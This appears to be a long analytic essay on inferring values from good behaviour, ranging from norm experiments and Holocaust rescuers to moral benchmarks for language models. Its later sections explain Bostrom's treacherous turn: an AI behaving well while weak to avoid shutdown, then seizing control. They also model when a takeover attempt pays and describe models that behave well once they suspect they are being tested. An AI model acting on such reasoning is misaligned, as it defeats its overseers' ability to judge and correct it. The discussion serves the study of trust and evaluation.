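In everyday life (the first column), all three people look equally good. Changing the norm distinguishes only the woman who follows current approval from the other two. As with the shopkeepers, we can tell the man with the fixed rule from the woman who cares about people only in a case where the rule does harm.

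Someone who changes with the norm may still care about others. Suppose helping a stranger costs 2 and does the stranger 8 worth of good. With w and r as in the shopkeepers' rule, a person helps when

8w + r ≥ 2 if the norm is to help, and 8w − r ≥ 2 if the norm forbids it.

Someone with r = 3 helps under the first norm even if w = 0, but helps under the second only if w is at least 0.625. A person with w = 0.5 would stop helping under the second norm, although they count the stranger's welfare half as much as their own. Their concern is worth 4, which is more than the norm alone (3) but less than the norm and the cost of helping combined (5).

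### One rule-breaker among seven

In *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following*, Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) varied one part of a norm, what other people visibly do. They had 7,033 Americans move a circle up a Y-shaped path where one branch paid $1 and the other 50 cents. The rule was to take the 50-cent branch. Unlike the traffic-light task, this one involves no waiting, so patience can't affect the result.

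Each participant first watched seven earlier players. When all seven had obeyed, 60.2% of participants obeyed too, compared with 54.5% when one of the seven had broken the rule. So seeing one player break the rule changed the behaviour of about one in ten of those who would otherwise have obeyed. The rest still obeyed, which fits the finding that about a fifth of participants at the red light waited whatever others did or thought.

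If people follow norms because they belong to a community, a rule-breaker from their own group should influence them more than one from another group. Bicchieri and colleagues divided participants by whether they saw a striped dress in a well-known photograph as blue and black or as white and gold. In a pilot, this division produced about as much favouritism as the one between Democrats and Republicans. One violation reduced obedience by 8 percentage points when all seven players came from the participant's own group, and by 5.6 points when all seven came from the other group.

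That difference could easily be due to chance. With about 700 people in each version, its margin of error is roughly 7 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate group effect. The rule also had no moral content and no connection to either group's identity. People may care much more about who breaks a rule when following it marks them as a good Catholic or a loyal gang member.

### Paying to enforce a harmful norm

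Nobody's welfare depended on the Y-shaped path. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) came closer to the test by changing the public-goods game so that contributing harmed the group. Each unit a player contributed returned only 0.2 to each of the four players, so the contributor lost 0.8 and the other three gained 0.6 between them. Concern for others could therefore justify contributing only if a player's w was at least 1.33, compared with 0.5 in the usual game.

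Players who could pay to punish each other contributed 3.4 units a round on average, compared with 0.7 for players who couldn't, but their groups ended up poorer. High contributors did most of the punishing and low contributors received most of it, just as in games where contributing helps.

Abbink and colleagues then showed the instructions to other people and rewarded them for correctly guessing how most respondents would judge each contribution. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate, although it was best for the group as a whole. They had apparently carried over a norm of contributing from situations where contributing does some good.

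Contributions fell almost to nothing when nobody could punish, so the norm had little force by itself and much of the compliance was probably prudence. The punishers are more interesting because they gave up money to enforce a rule that made the group worse off. Abbink and colleagues can't rule out that some punishers were morally committed to generosity regardless of what others thought, like the man with the fixed rule of honesty.

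### Punishing the generous in 16 cities

In the usual public-goods game, contributing helps the group, and people who punish free-riders seem to be defending the common good. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play ten rounds of this game in groups. In one version, players could also pay one token to make another member of their group lose three.

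In every city, some students punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. In Boston it was rare, but in Muscat and Athens students punished generous players about as heavily as free-riders. Here are the average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in five of the cities:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
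| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

A researcher who used only the version of the game without punishment would conclude that students in Muscat were slightly more cooperative than students in Boston and twice as cooperative as students in Melbourne. In the version with punishment, the Muscat students cooperated much less than either group. The students' concern for others is unlikely to differ that much between two versions of a game, so the scores with punishment largely reflect how each group enforced cooperation.

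Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. This resembles Weil's finding that the effect of education on anti-Semitism depends on the country. But the cities differ in much besides their norms, and Herrmann and colleagues didn't test the effect of changing them.

It is also unclear whether antisocial punishers were following a norm. Herrmann and colleagues think revenge is the most likely motive in most places. Players didn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects, and people who had just been punished tended to do more antisocial punishing in the next round. Some punishers may even have wanted to get fairly generous players to give more.

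Irwin and Horne's *A normative explanation of antisocial punishment* (2013) found that a clear pattern of typical behaviour in a group encouraged people to punish unusually generous members, but did not encourage them to punish free-riders. This suggests that some people punish generosity because it is abnormal, even when they benefit from it. *‘Altruistic’ and ‘antisocial’ punishers are one and the same* (Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues, 2014) argues that the people who punish free-riders are often the same people who punish cooperators. If this is right, paying to punish a free-rider is poor evidence of caring about the group.

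### People who rescued Jews

Nazi rule changed norms on a scale no experimenter could attempt. The authorities made sheltering Jews a crime, and in occupied Poland they could kill a whole family for it. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial authority, has recognised fewer than 30,000 non-Jewish rescuers across Europe. The true number is certainly higher, but rescuers were a tiny minority.

People who rescued Jews in Nazi-occupied Poland appear to have been guided by the victims' welfare when the norm changed, and many probably were. The sociologist Nechama Tec (1986) studied these rescuers and found that class, education and politics did little to distinguish them from others. She was struck by their independence. Many did not fit in well with the people around them, and they had a long habit of helping the needy.

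For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews during the Holocaust and classified what had moved them to help the first time. They found that 37% had acted mainly out of direct concern for the victim, 11% out of independent moral principle, and 52% out of obligation to a group whose rules they felt bound to follow, such as a church or a resistance network. In the French village of Le Chambon-sur-Lignon, where a Protestant pastor urged his congregation to shelter refugees, refusing would have gone against local expectations.

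So about half of these rescuers may have been following a norm. The Nazis had changed the law, but not every congregation or family had changed what it expected of its members. The interviews took place decades later, and people may describe a frightening decision more neatly than they made it. An act can also have several motives, and a man who took in a child because his priest asked him to may have come to love the child.

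Not rescuing anyone is weak evidence of indifference. A parent who cared deeply about a Jewish neighbour could still refuse to risk her own children's lives. Whether people were asked to help also mattered. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish (2000) reanalysed interviews from the Oliners' project and found that nearly everybody in the sample who was asked for help agreed. People in hiding presumably asked those they trusted, so this doesn't mean that most Europeans would have agreed.

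### The Nuremberg scores

Before the trial of the leading Nazis at Nuremberg, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave 21 of the defendants a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue intelligence test. The Vintage News (2016) reports an average of 128, which only about 2% of people reach. History Room (2021) lists scores from 106 for Julius Streicher, who published a viciously anti-Semitic newspaper, to 143 for Hjalmar Schacht, a banker and former economics minister.

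The tribunal acquitted Schacht, so Arthur Seyss-Inquart is a better example of a brilliant criminal. He scored 141 and governed the occupied Netherlands while the Germans deported most of its Jews to their deaths. Karl Dönitz scored 138. According to Famous Trials, he had ordered submarine crews not to rescue survivors from the ships they sank, and he complained about sharing the dock with the politicians he blamed for the crimes.

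These scores show that high intelligence can go with taking part in enormous crimes, but not how common the combination is. Prosecutors chose the defendants because they had run a modern state and its armed forces, and people who reach such positions tend to score well in any country. To learn whether intelligence made Germans more or less likely to take part, we would need scores for ordinary Germans, including those who refused.

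Several defendants had led respectable lives under earlier governments. Seyss-Inquart had been a lawyer in Vienna, and Konstantin von Neurath a career diplomat. Their records from the early 1920s would have given little warning of what they did later. We can't tell from the test scores whether they came to believe in the new norms, wanted promotion or had held such goals all along.

### What an absorbed norm leaves open

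The objection is right that an absorbed norm can be a final goal. Someone who tells the truth to his own disadvantage, with nobody watching, values honesty as fully as most people value anything. Having learned it from his parents doesn't make it less of a value, because people learn much of their concern for strangers in the same way. A habit of honesty may also be more reliable than kindness, which can fade when people are tired or dislike the person they are dealing with.

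But the content of his norms comes from his community. If he had grown up where people admired cheating outsiders, he might have absorbed that norm just as sincerely. We can't tell from his conduct at home whether he would have, or what he would do if the norms around him changed now. Some people would keep the rules they grew up with, as some rescuers did, while others would adjust, as the diplomats in New York seem to have done when they collected more parking tickets the longer they stayed.

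## What does good behaviour reveal about an agent that foresees its consequences?

Employers, voters and friends usually have to judge whether someone is trustworthy from a record of good behaviour under ordinary conditions, because they can't change a whole country's norms to test one person. How strongly that record supports trusting someone depends on whether an untrustworthy person could also have produced it.

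A cashier whose customers sometimes overpay by £10 has returned the money ten times out of ten. Her final goals may be good, and she may return the money because she cares about the customers, or she may want the money but return it whenever keeping it would put her job at risk. In the shopkeepers' decision rule, she has a high w in the first case and returns the money only because of the sanction in the second.

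### Ten good acts

The rule for updating on evidence is

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio,

where the odds compare "she is honest" with "she is calculating". Suppose the odds are even to begin with, and that an honest cashier returns the money 98% of the time, because even honest people get distracted. If a calculating cashier is also impulsive and manages only 50%, each return is 0.98/0.50 = 1.96 times as probable from an honest one. Ten independent returns multiply the odds by 1.96¹⁰, or about 837, and the probability that she is honest goes from 50% to 99.9%.

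If a calculating cashier is far-sighted and returns the money 97% of the time, ten returns multiply the odds of honesty by only (0.98/0.97)¹⁰, or 1.11, and the probability of honesty rises to 52.6%. An observer would need about 656 independent returns to reach a ratio of 837.

| How often a calculating cashier returns the money | Likelihood ratio after ten returns | Probability that the cashier is honest |
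|---|---|---|
| 50% | 837 | 99.9% |
| 80% | 7.6 | 88% |
| 90% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 97% | 1.11 | 52.6% |
| 99% | 0.90 | 47% |

The honest cashier behaves the same in every row. If intelligence makes people more far-sighted, a clean record is weaker evidence of good values in an intelligent person than in an impulsive one.

In the bottom row, ten good acts are slight evidence that the cashier is calculating, because a calculating cashier makes fewer mistakes. If the honest cashier is absent-minded and acts well only 95% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.66 and the probability of honesty to 40%. An employer who promoted the cashier with the cleaner record would tend to promote the calculating one over the honest one.

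Lapses are also less informative when an agent foresees the consequences of its behaviour. Suppose an honest cashier keeps an overpayment 2% of the time, while a calculating cashier keeps it 50% of the time if impulsive and 3% if far-sighted. A single lapse is then 25 times as likely from an impulsive calculating cashier as from an honest one, but only 1.5 times as likely from a far-sighted calculating cashier.

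The cashier's record adds little to whatever other grounds someone had for trusting her, but it doesn't weaken them, so it is no reason for suspicion. Someone who was 90% confident in her beforehand would be about 91% confident after ten returns, even if the alternative is the far-sighted cashier.

### Ten acts under one camera

The figure of 837 also assumes the ten returns are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose a calculating cashier returns the money if she believes the shop's camera works and keeps it if she doesn't. There is a 50% chance that she believes it, and she never changes her mind. She still has a 50% chance of returning any one overpayment, but she also has a 50% chance of returning all ten. If the returns were independent, that second chance would be only 0.1%.

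An honest cashier returns all ten with a probability of 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, and the probability of honesty is 62%. A longer spotless record is weaker evidence of honesty. An honest cashier has only a 13% chance of returning a hundred out of a hundred, so a perfect record of that length would suggest fear of the camera rather than honesty. The employer would learn much more from one day with the camera visibly broken than from ten more days with it working.

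Social scientists have the same difficulty with cooperation. Elster (2005) notes that far-sighted egoists may cooperate in repeated games, and may also give generously or even punish other people's bad behaviour to build a reputation for altruism. *Signaling Discount Rates* (2001) discusses the legal scholar Eric Posner's theory that people often follow norms to show that they value the future enough to be good partners. If Posner is right, good conduct is evidence of patience, and people read it that way. That may be all a business partner needs to know, since a patient egoist will keep a contract for as long as the relationship is worth having.

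### Many goals, one pattern of behaviour

The cashier example compared only two of many possible goals. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. They represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns each action in each situation a number for how good it is for the agent. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out the full set of reward functions that would make a given pattern of behaviour optimal. This set always includes the function that gives every action a reward of zero, because any behaviour is then optimal.

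Ng and Russell assumed that the agent chooses perfectly. People don't, so an observer has to infer both what they want and what mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that any goal fits any behaviour if the observer can assume a suitable way of choosing.

Suppose the cashier returns overpayments when the camera is on and keeps them when it is off. The numbers below measure how much better returning the money is than keeping it, by her own standards. The first three explanations are Armstrong and Mindermann's, applied to her case.

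| What she might want | Camera on | Camera off | How she might choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does | +1 | −1 | takes the better option |
| To do the exact opposite | −1 | +1 | takes the worse option |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | follows a fixed routine |
| Money and a secure job | +40 | −10 | takes the better option |
| To be honest | +5 | +5 | takes the better option only when a camera reminds her |

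All five explanations predict her behaviour perfectly. Watching her in new situations can't show which one is correct, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the goal and the way of choosing. Applying the way of choosing to the goal produces the behaviour, so no correct explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The first three rows are close to that minimum, because a programmer can build each of them from the behaviour with a line or two of code, such as "reward whatever she does".

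A realistic explanation of a person's choices probably needs a longer program, because it has to include details of human error. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate explanation would have to include the size of each such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture and acknowledge that a program's length depends on the programming language.

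Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we reverse both the goal in an explanation of someone's behaviour and the way the person chooses, the predictions stay the same, because the two reversals cancel out. The program that expresses the reversed explanation is hardly any longer than the original.

In daily life we can rule out the cashier who always takes the worse option, because we assume that people are roughly competent at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann say that people must share some assumptions like this, since they often agree about each other's motives, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone. But assuming rough competence doesn't decide between the last two rows, because a selfish woman who plans well and an honest woman with a weak will are both ordinary people.

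The cashier's attitude to the camera might help distinguish weakness of will from selfishness. An honest but weak-willed cashier might ask the manager to leave it on to help her resist temptation, whereas a selfish one would be glad to have it removed. This test also assumes that she plans sensibly about cameras even though she doesn't always act sensibly about money.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that an agent's goal can be identified from its behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, if better choices are more probable than worse ones in a known way. Suppose helping a neighbour costs $4. One woman values helping at $5 for its own sake, and another expects a favour worth $10 next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the favour is worth $9 today, so both women help. With a discount factor of 0.3, it is worth only $3, so only the woman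 who values helping still does it. Proto and colleagues made a similar change by shortening the expected length of a match, and cooperation fell.

### Good behaviour as a strategy

Calculating people are most dangerous when good behaviour earns them power. A cashier who wants to steal a million pounds has good reason to return £10 overpayments for years, until the shop makes her finance director.

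*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), makes this argument about machines. It describes a future in which driverless vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents as they become smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in an isolated environment, find that its behaviour improves as its intelligence increases, and release it, with disastrous results. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and then pursues its own goals without warning once it is strong enough.

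If an agent foresees the consequences of its actions, its good behaviour doesn't show whether it will later try to seize control. Suppose it gets a payoff of 20 from continuing to behave well, 100 from a successful attempt to seize control, and nothing from a failed one. An attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20%. An agent with a 1% chance and an agent with a 19% chance therefore behave equally well, and their conduct doesn't reveal their goals or how close they are to the threshold. Even with a 25% chance, an agent that expects its chances to improve may prefer to wait.

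The alignment forum entry *Treacherous Turn* adds that a weak agent may behave well because trade is its best option, or because it wants to keep its operators from shutting it down or changing its goals. Bostrom also imagines an AI that doesn't mind its own destruction and malfunctions in a way that reassures the engineers, so that they put more trust in a successor with similar goals.

An AI can make this turn without deceit. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and making money. Later it becomes clever enough to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its goal never changed, and its early helpfulness was genuine. If an interviewer with a perfect lie detector had asked whether it wanted the sponsor to be happy, it would have truthfully said yes,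 and the interviewer would have had no cause for alarm.

No amount of good behaviour can clear the machine, but a likelihood ratio near 1 doesn't count against it either. Bostrom's argument implies that people who expected bad goals for other reasons shouldn't worry less because the tests went well. It doesn't show on its own that bad goals are probable.

The argument also applies less to an agent's behaviour before it could plan. A three-year-old who comforts a crying child is unlikely to be doing it to build a reputation. If a machine had bad goals before it could foresee how its operators would respond, it would probably have shown some sign of them. Early good behaviour is therefore better evidence of an agent's values than later good behaviour, as long as its goals stay the same as it learns. People's goals sometimes change, as those of some Nuremberg defendants may have.

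### Why pretending might not pay

The philosopher David Gauthier and the economist Robert Frank argue that people often gain more from sincerity than from pretence. If they are right, calculating agents should be less common and easier to spot than we would expect from the argument so far.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argues from self-interest. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier holds that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because no other attainable disposition does better in dealings with them. People cooperate with those they recognise as cooperators, so someone who would cheat when it is advantageous loses opportunities to cooperate.

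The Warwick payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma show how good the recognition has to be. Suppose sincere people cooperate only when they take their partner to be sincere, and pretenders always defect. Let x be the share of sincere people, a the chance that two sincere people recognise each other, and b the chance that a sincere person mistakes a pretender for a sincere one. Two sincere people who recognise each other gain 23 each, compared with mutual defection. When a pretender fools someone, the pretender gains 25 and the victim loses 13. On average, sincere people earn more than pretenders when

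23·a·x > b·(13 + 12x).

If half the population is sincere and sincere people recognise each other 80% of the time, they do better than pretenders as long as pretenders fool them less than 48% of the time. If only a tenth of the population is sincere, the limit drops to about 13%. If pretenders pass for sincere as often as sincere people do, the pretenders always do better.

Even where Gauthier's argument succeeds, it covers only partners who have something to offer. His cooperator needn't do anything for a stranger who can't return the favour, so the disposition to cooperate is narrower than general concern for others.

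Frank's *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) explains how people could recognise sincerity, using the example of a blush. A blush may expose a lie, but it gives others a reason to trust people who blush easily. Frank's later book, *Passions Within Reason*, develops the idea that emotions commit people to keeping their word. Ramsey and Deem's *Empathy and the Evolutionary Emergence of Guilt* distinguishes two ways this could have evolved: guilt earns people a good reputation by keeping them honest, and emotions cause involuntary expressions that are hard to fake.

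Frank points out that people discount the future heavily, so a calculating person may cheat even when the later damage to their reputation is larger than the immediate gain. Suppose cheating brings a gain of 10 now and a loss of 30 later. With a discount factor of δ = 0.3, the loss counts as only 9, and a purely calculating person cheats. Someone who expects to feel immediate guilt equivalent to a loss of 2 faces a total loss of 11 and stays honest. Among impatient people, then, those with a conscience will have better records, and a good record is fairly good evidence of a conscience. For a patient person with δ = 0.9, the later loss counts as 27, which is enough to deter cheating with or without guilt.

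In *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, an otherwise admiring review, Collins (2012) makes a similar criticism. Collins thinks rational calculation can sometimes play the role Frank gives to emotion, and remarks that people with higher IQs are more trustworthy but, Collins believes, no more emotional. Ramsey and Deem's objection is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to infer motives from past behaviour, because a reputation reflects whether a person cooperated, and other people can't see whether the cause was guilt, sympathy or fear.

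### Can people recognise a cooperator?

Experiments give some support to the idea that people can recognise cooperators. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) uses evidence from six studies with about 700 participants. Students talked for 10 to 30 minutes, knowing they would then play a prisoner's dilemma, and afterwards predicted what their partners would do. The odds that they predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who cooperated as for partners who defected, with a margin of error from 1.34 to 3.57.

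This is only slightly better than chance. If the students expected 70% of the defectors to cooperate, that ratio means they expected it of about 84% of the cooperators. A favourable impression would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which would raise a 50% probability of cooperation to 54%. The six studies also disagreed, and one found no accuracy. The students were predicting a single choice, so a correct prediction doesn't show that they had identified the motive behind it.

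Without advance notice of the game, people seem to do worse at predicting each other's choices. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes and then surprised them with a prisoner's dilemma. The students couldn't predict each other's choices. Among other people who watched the conversations on video, only those who hadn't heard about the game came close to beating chance. Four gestures that an earlier experiment had linked to defection, including crossed arms and touching one's face, did not predict it here.

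Manson and colleagues also found that students with more callous and manipulative traits defected mainly against partners who had interrupted them often or with whom they had found nothing in common. Someone who never interrupts and easily finds common ground might therefore form a much better opinion of a callous acquaintance than other people do.

Another difficulty for Frank's theory is that cheats evolve too. Manson and colleagues point out that a mutation that let defectors easily send the signals of sincerity would spread. They add that a continuing arms race between deceivers and sceptics could produce frequent cooperation and rare exploitation. Collins notes that Frank expects a mixture of honest people and cheats. Cheats do well when nearly everyone is honest, because people stop checking, but as cheats become common, honest people take more trouble to find each other. On either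 account some cheats survive, so a pleasant manner can't rule out that someone is a cheat.

### Limited foresight and known origins

People who only pretend to be moral also have to judge correctly, again and again, when it is safe to cheat. Someone who has no wish to cheat doesn't need to keep track of whether they are being watched. In *Moral Reputation*, Sperber and Baumard suggest that the best way to secure a good reputation may be to have genuine moral motives, although they think people probably evolved a separate concern for reputation as well.

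A long record of behaviour can expose pretenders who misjudge. A pretender who makes a visible mistake on 1% of occasions has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through a thousand occasions without one. A long, clean record is therefore good evidence about ordinary people who have had many varied chances to cheat, such as a spouse of thirty years. It is weaker evidence against a cautious pretender who takes few risks, cheating only when the prize is very large.

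Knowing how an agent was formed is a different kind of evidence, because it affects the odds that the agent has good values before we look at its behaviour. We know that other people share our biology, that most grew up with parents who cared for them, and that they feel at least some sympathy. We therefore have good reason to put the probability that a stranger has good values well above 50% when we first meet them.

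An agent's history is evidence of its values only if it would have shaped the agent's goals and not just its conduct. A bank that promotes cashiers with clean records will promote both honest people and skilful pretenders. Training a machine by rewarding approved answers may have the same problem, because a system whose goal is to give good answers and a system whose goal is to get the reward can both produce approved answers. If so, knowing that a machine was trained this way is much less reassuring than knowing that a child had loving parents.

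### Evidence that survives greater capability

Most of these replies become weaker as agents become more capable, most clearly the one that appeals to limited foresight. If a pretender's rate of visible mistakes falls from 1% to 0.01%, its chance of a spotless record over a thousand occasions rises from almost zero to about 90%.

Recognition may weaken too, although observers can also improve. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* notes that a contest between mindreading and manipulation could end in a standoff or give one side an advantage. Gauthier's argument also requires agents to depend on each other, since an agent that can take what it wants by force loses little if others refuse to deal with it. Knowledge of an agent's origins is more robust, because skill does not change how the agent came to have its goals, although a skilful agent may be able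 to mislead people about it.

Some conduct remains informative because it would go against the interests of someone only pretending to be good. Suppose honest people would make a certain sacrifice 60% of the time, and calculating people only 5% of the time because they see no benefit to themselves. Seeing someone make that sacrifice once multiplies the odds that they are honest by 12 and raises the probability from 50% to 92%, a far larger increase than ten returned overpayments produced. A refusal is weaker evidence, lowering the probability from 50% to about 30%, because many honest people would refuse too. How people behave when norms change is informative for the same reason, since people who are good only for approval have no reason to protect somebody their neighbours want to harm.

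A sacrifice is evidence of an agent's values only if it is larger than anything the agent expects to gain from it, including trust. A dishonest cashier who thinks a promotion would give her a 10% chance of stealing £1 million would give up as much as £100,000 to be promoted. If a cashier hands back a £10,000 overpayment, her manager will be impressed, but a thief hoping for that promotion would hand it back too.

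The best evidence therefore comes when an agent has nothing to gain from behaving well, as when the cashier finds £10,000 on her last day before retirement, with the camera gone and no need for a reference. However, a capable agent may suspect that such an opportunity is a test, and if it thinks it is probably being tested, it has the usual reasons to behave. Its doubts would disappear if it had so much power that nobody could punish it. Its conduct would then reveal a great deal about its goals, but by that time nobody could take the power back.

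## What do moral tests of language models measure?

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, partly by rewarding answers that people approve of. Millions of people ask language models for personal advice, and some models now act on a user's behalf with little supervision. Researchers therefore want to know how moral these systems are, and they have adapted many of their tests from those psychologists give to people.

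A high score is harder to interpret in a model than in a person. Models learn from text full of people saying what they approve of and condemn, including published moral dilemmas and arguments about the answers. Later training rewards approved answers directly. Most moral tests consist of questions where raters like the helpful answer. On these questions, a model that bases its answers on what would help people will agree with one that bases them on what raters like.

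*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack moral competence if the term requires motivation and concern for others. Even if models have no motives to test, as a sceptic might say, researchers can still ask what a model's answers depend on and whether they would stay the same in untested situations.

### Human questionnaires

*Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of the field, reports that Khandelwal and colleagues gave models the Defining Issues Test in six languages in 2024. In English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, GPT-4's P scores were comparable to graduate students' scores. In Hindi, two weaker models, ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat, did no better than random answers would. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but they are still difficult to interpret.

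The test asks people to pick out principled considerations from a list. This should be easy for a model trained on a great deal of moral philosophy, and its training data probably included Kohlberg's stages. The Hindi scores suggest that the test depends heavily on reading ability, as Sanders and her colleagues suspected from their results with gifted teenagers. A model can also answer as a conservative or a radical on request, like the students who raised their scores by answering as someone else. Its usual score therefore reflects how its developers trained it to answer by default.

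Questionnaire answers are also a poor guide to what models say about particular cases. According to the same review, Nunes and colleagues compared the general values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed with their judgements of concrete situations. The general values accounted for only 1 to 10% of the variation in the concrete judgements, compared with 17 to 38% in people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared 17 models' questionnaire scores with the advice they gave in dilemmas, such as one about a product upgrade that would force customers to buy again. The scores did not match the advice, and some suggested the opposite of what the models advised.

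Models also give more flattering answers about themselves when a questionnaire is easy to recognise. Aadesh Salecha and colleagues (2024) gave several models a standard personality survey and varied how many questions each model saw at once. When they saw more questions, models could detect that they were being assessed, and their answers shifted towards desirable traits such as agreeableness. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.2 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person above 88% of the population. Reversing the wording of the questions reduced the shift but did not remove it, so a tendency to agree with statements can't fully explain it.

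In a person, we would call this socially desirable responding and suspect prudence. A model's answers could shift without anything like a fear of disapproval, because training may have linked personality tests with favourable self-descriptions. The audience can matter too. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) found that two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the wrongness of acts differently depending on who the user was. Larger models that reason at length before answering may give more consistent ratings.

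### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The two are hard to tell apart because a model may imitate moral reasoning from its training text. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

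They propose adversarial tests, which are questions designed to make imitation fail. One of their cases concerns a man who donates sperm so that his infertile son can have a child. Combining it with other checks that they and their co-author Joshua May recommend gives a test like this:

1. The tester describes the donation. It takes place through a licensed clinic, and everyone involved knows about it and agrees. The case is unusual, so the model is unlikely to have seen many discussions of it.
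2. The tester asks whether the donation is acceptable and why. An answer that condemns it as incest has probably copied a pattern, because the donor and the mother are not related and do not have sex. A worry about family pressure on the son would at least fit the facts.
3. The tester changes something that matters. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Moral evaluations*, their notes for a Stanford class, pair the clinic donation with a version in which the father insists on sex with his son's wife and asks her to hide it. The verdict should change.
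4. The tester changes something that doesn't matter, such as the day of the week or the format of the question. The verdict should stay the same.
5. The tester objects to the answer. If the model abandons a sound answer, or reaches one only after the tester supplies the evidence, the result is weak evidence of competence.

The fourth step is harder for models than it looks. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, quotes Haas and colleagues on a study in which models gave different, even opposite, answers to the same questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or short open answer. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes models that answered "no" to moral dilemmas more often than "yes" and favoured inaction over action.

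*Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) found a real mistake in a similar case. An infertile couple wanted sperm from the wife's brother, which would make the child's genetic parents brother and sister. One of the best-performing models approved and encouraged the plan. Testers learn much more from this case and the father's donation together than from either alone, because a model that condemned every donation within a family would get only this case right, and a model that approved them all would get only the father's donation right.

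Adversarial tests are useful only briefly, however. Haas and colleagues' example has been public since February 2026, so later models may have learned from discussions of it. Testers need a steady supply of new cases and agreement on the right answers. Haas and colleagues add that morality varies between cultures, and that developing tests suited to each may require a global effort.

Even a model that passed every such test might lack moral goals, because competence in this sense means only that the answer depends on the right features of the case. A system whose only goal was to please its raters would also have reason to consider who gets hurt, because raters care about that. Ethics professors can also identify what matters in a case, yet they behave no better than their colleagues.

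### Marking the reasoning

*MOREBENCH* (2025) evaluates how a model reasons instead of which verdict it reaches. Fifty-three people with a background in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Another language model checks which criteria a response meets.

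The researchers ran 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas and mostly scored the models' reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its final answer.

| Type of criterion | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoids harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |
| Sets out a clear process | 53.6% |
| Identifies the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Helps the person find a way forward | 50.1% |
| Weighs the considerations against each other | 47.9% |

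The paper's text gives lower averages for the first and last rows (77.5% and 41.5%), but its results for individual models average to the figures here.

*Language Model Moral Competence* takes these results to mean that models have learned to be inoffensive without the reasoning that would justify it. But a trace has to say something to meet a criterion about weighing considerations, while it can meet some harm criteria by leaving something out. For example, a blank page would meet a criterion against giving harmful advice.

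Scores on traces can also mislead readers about particular models. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied only 26.9% of the criteria for weighing considerations, the lowest share of all. Models like this one tend to show a summary of the trace that leaves out much of the original. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) scored final answers from 13 models against the same criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 75.1 out of 100.

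Zhu and Lazar think the benchmark underrates models. The philosophers were supposed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but GPT-5.4 judged 44% of the criteria too specific and proposed more general versions. After a second model reviewed the changes, the average score for final answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Looser criteria would raise anyone's score, so the increase alone doesn't prove that models reason well. But the original standard was demanding. When experts wrote what they considered high-quality reasoning for 30 of the dilemmas, in about 500 words each, they averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1.

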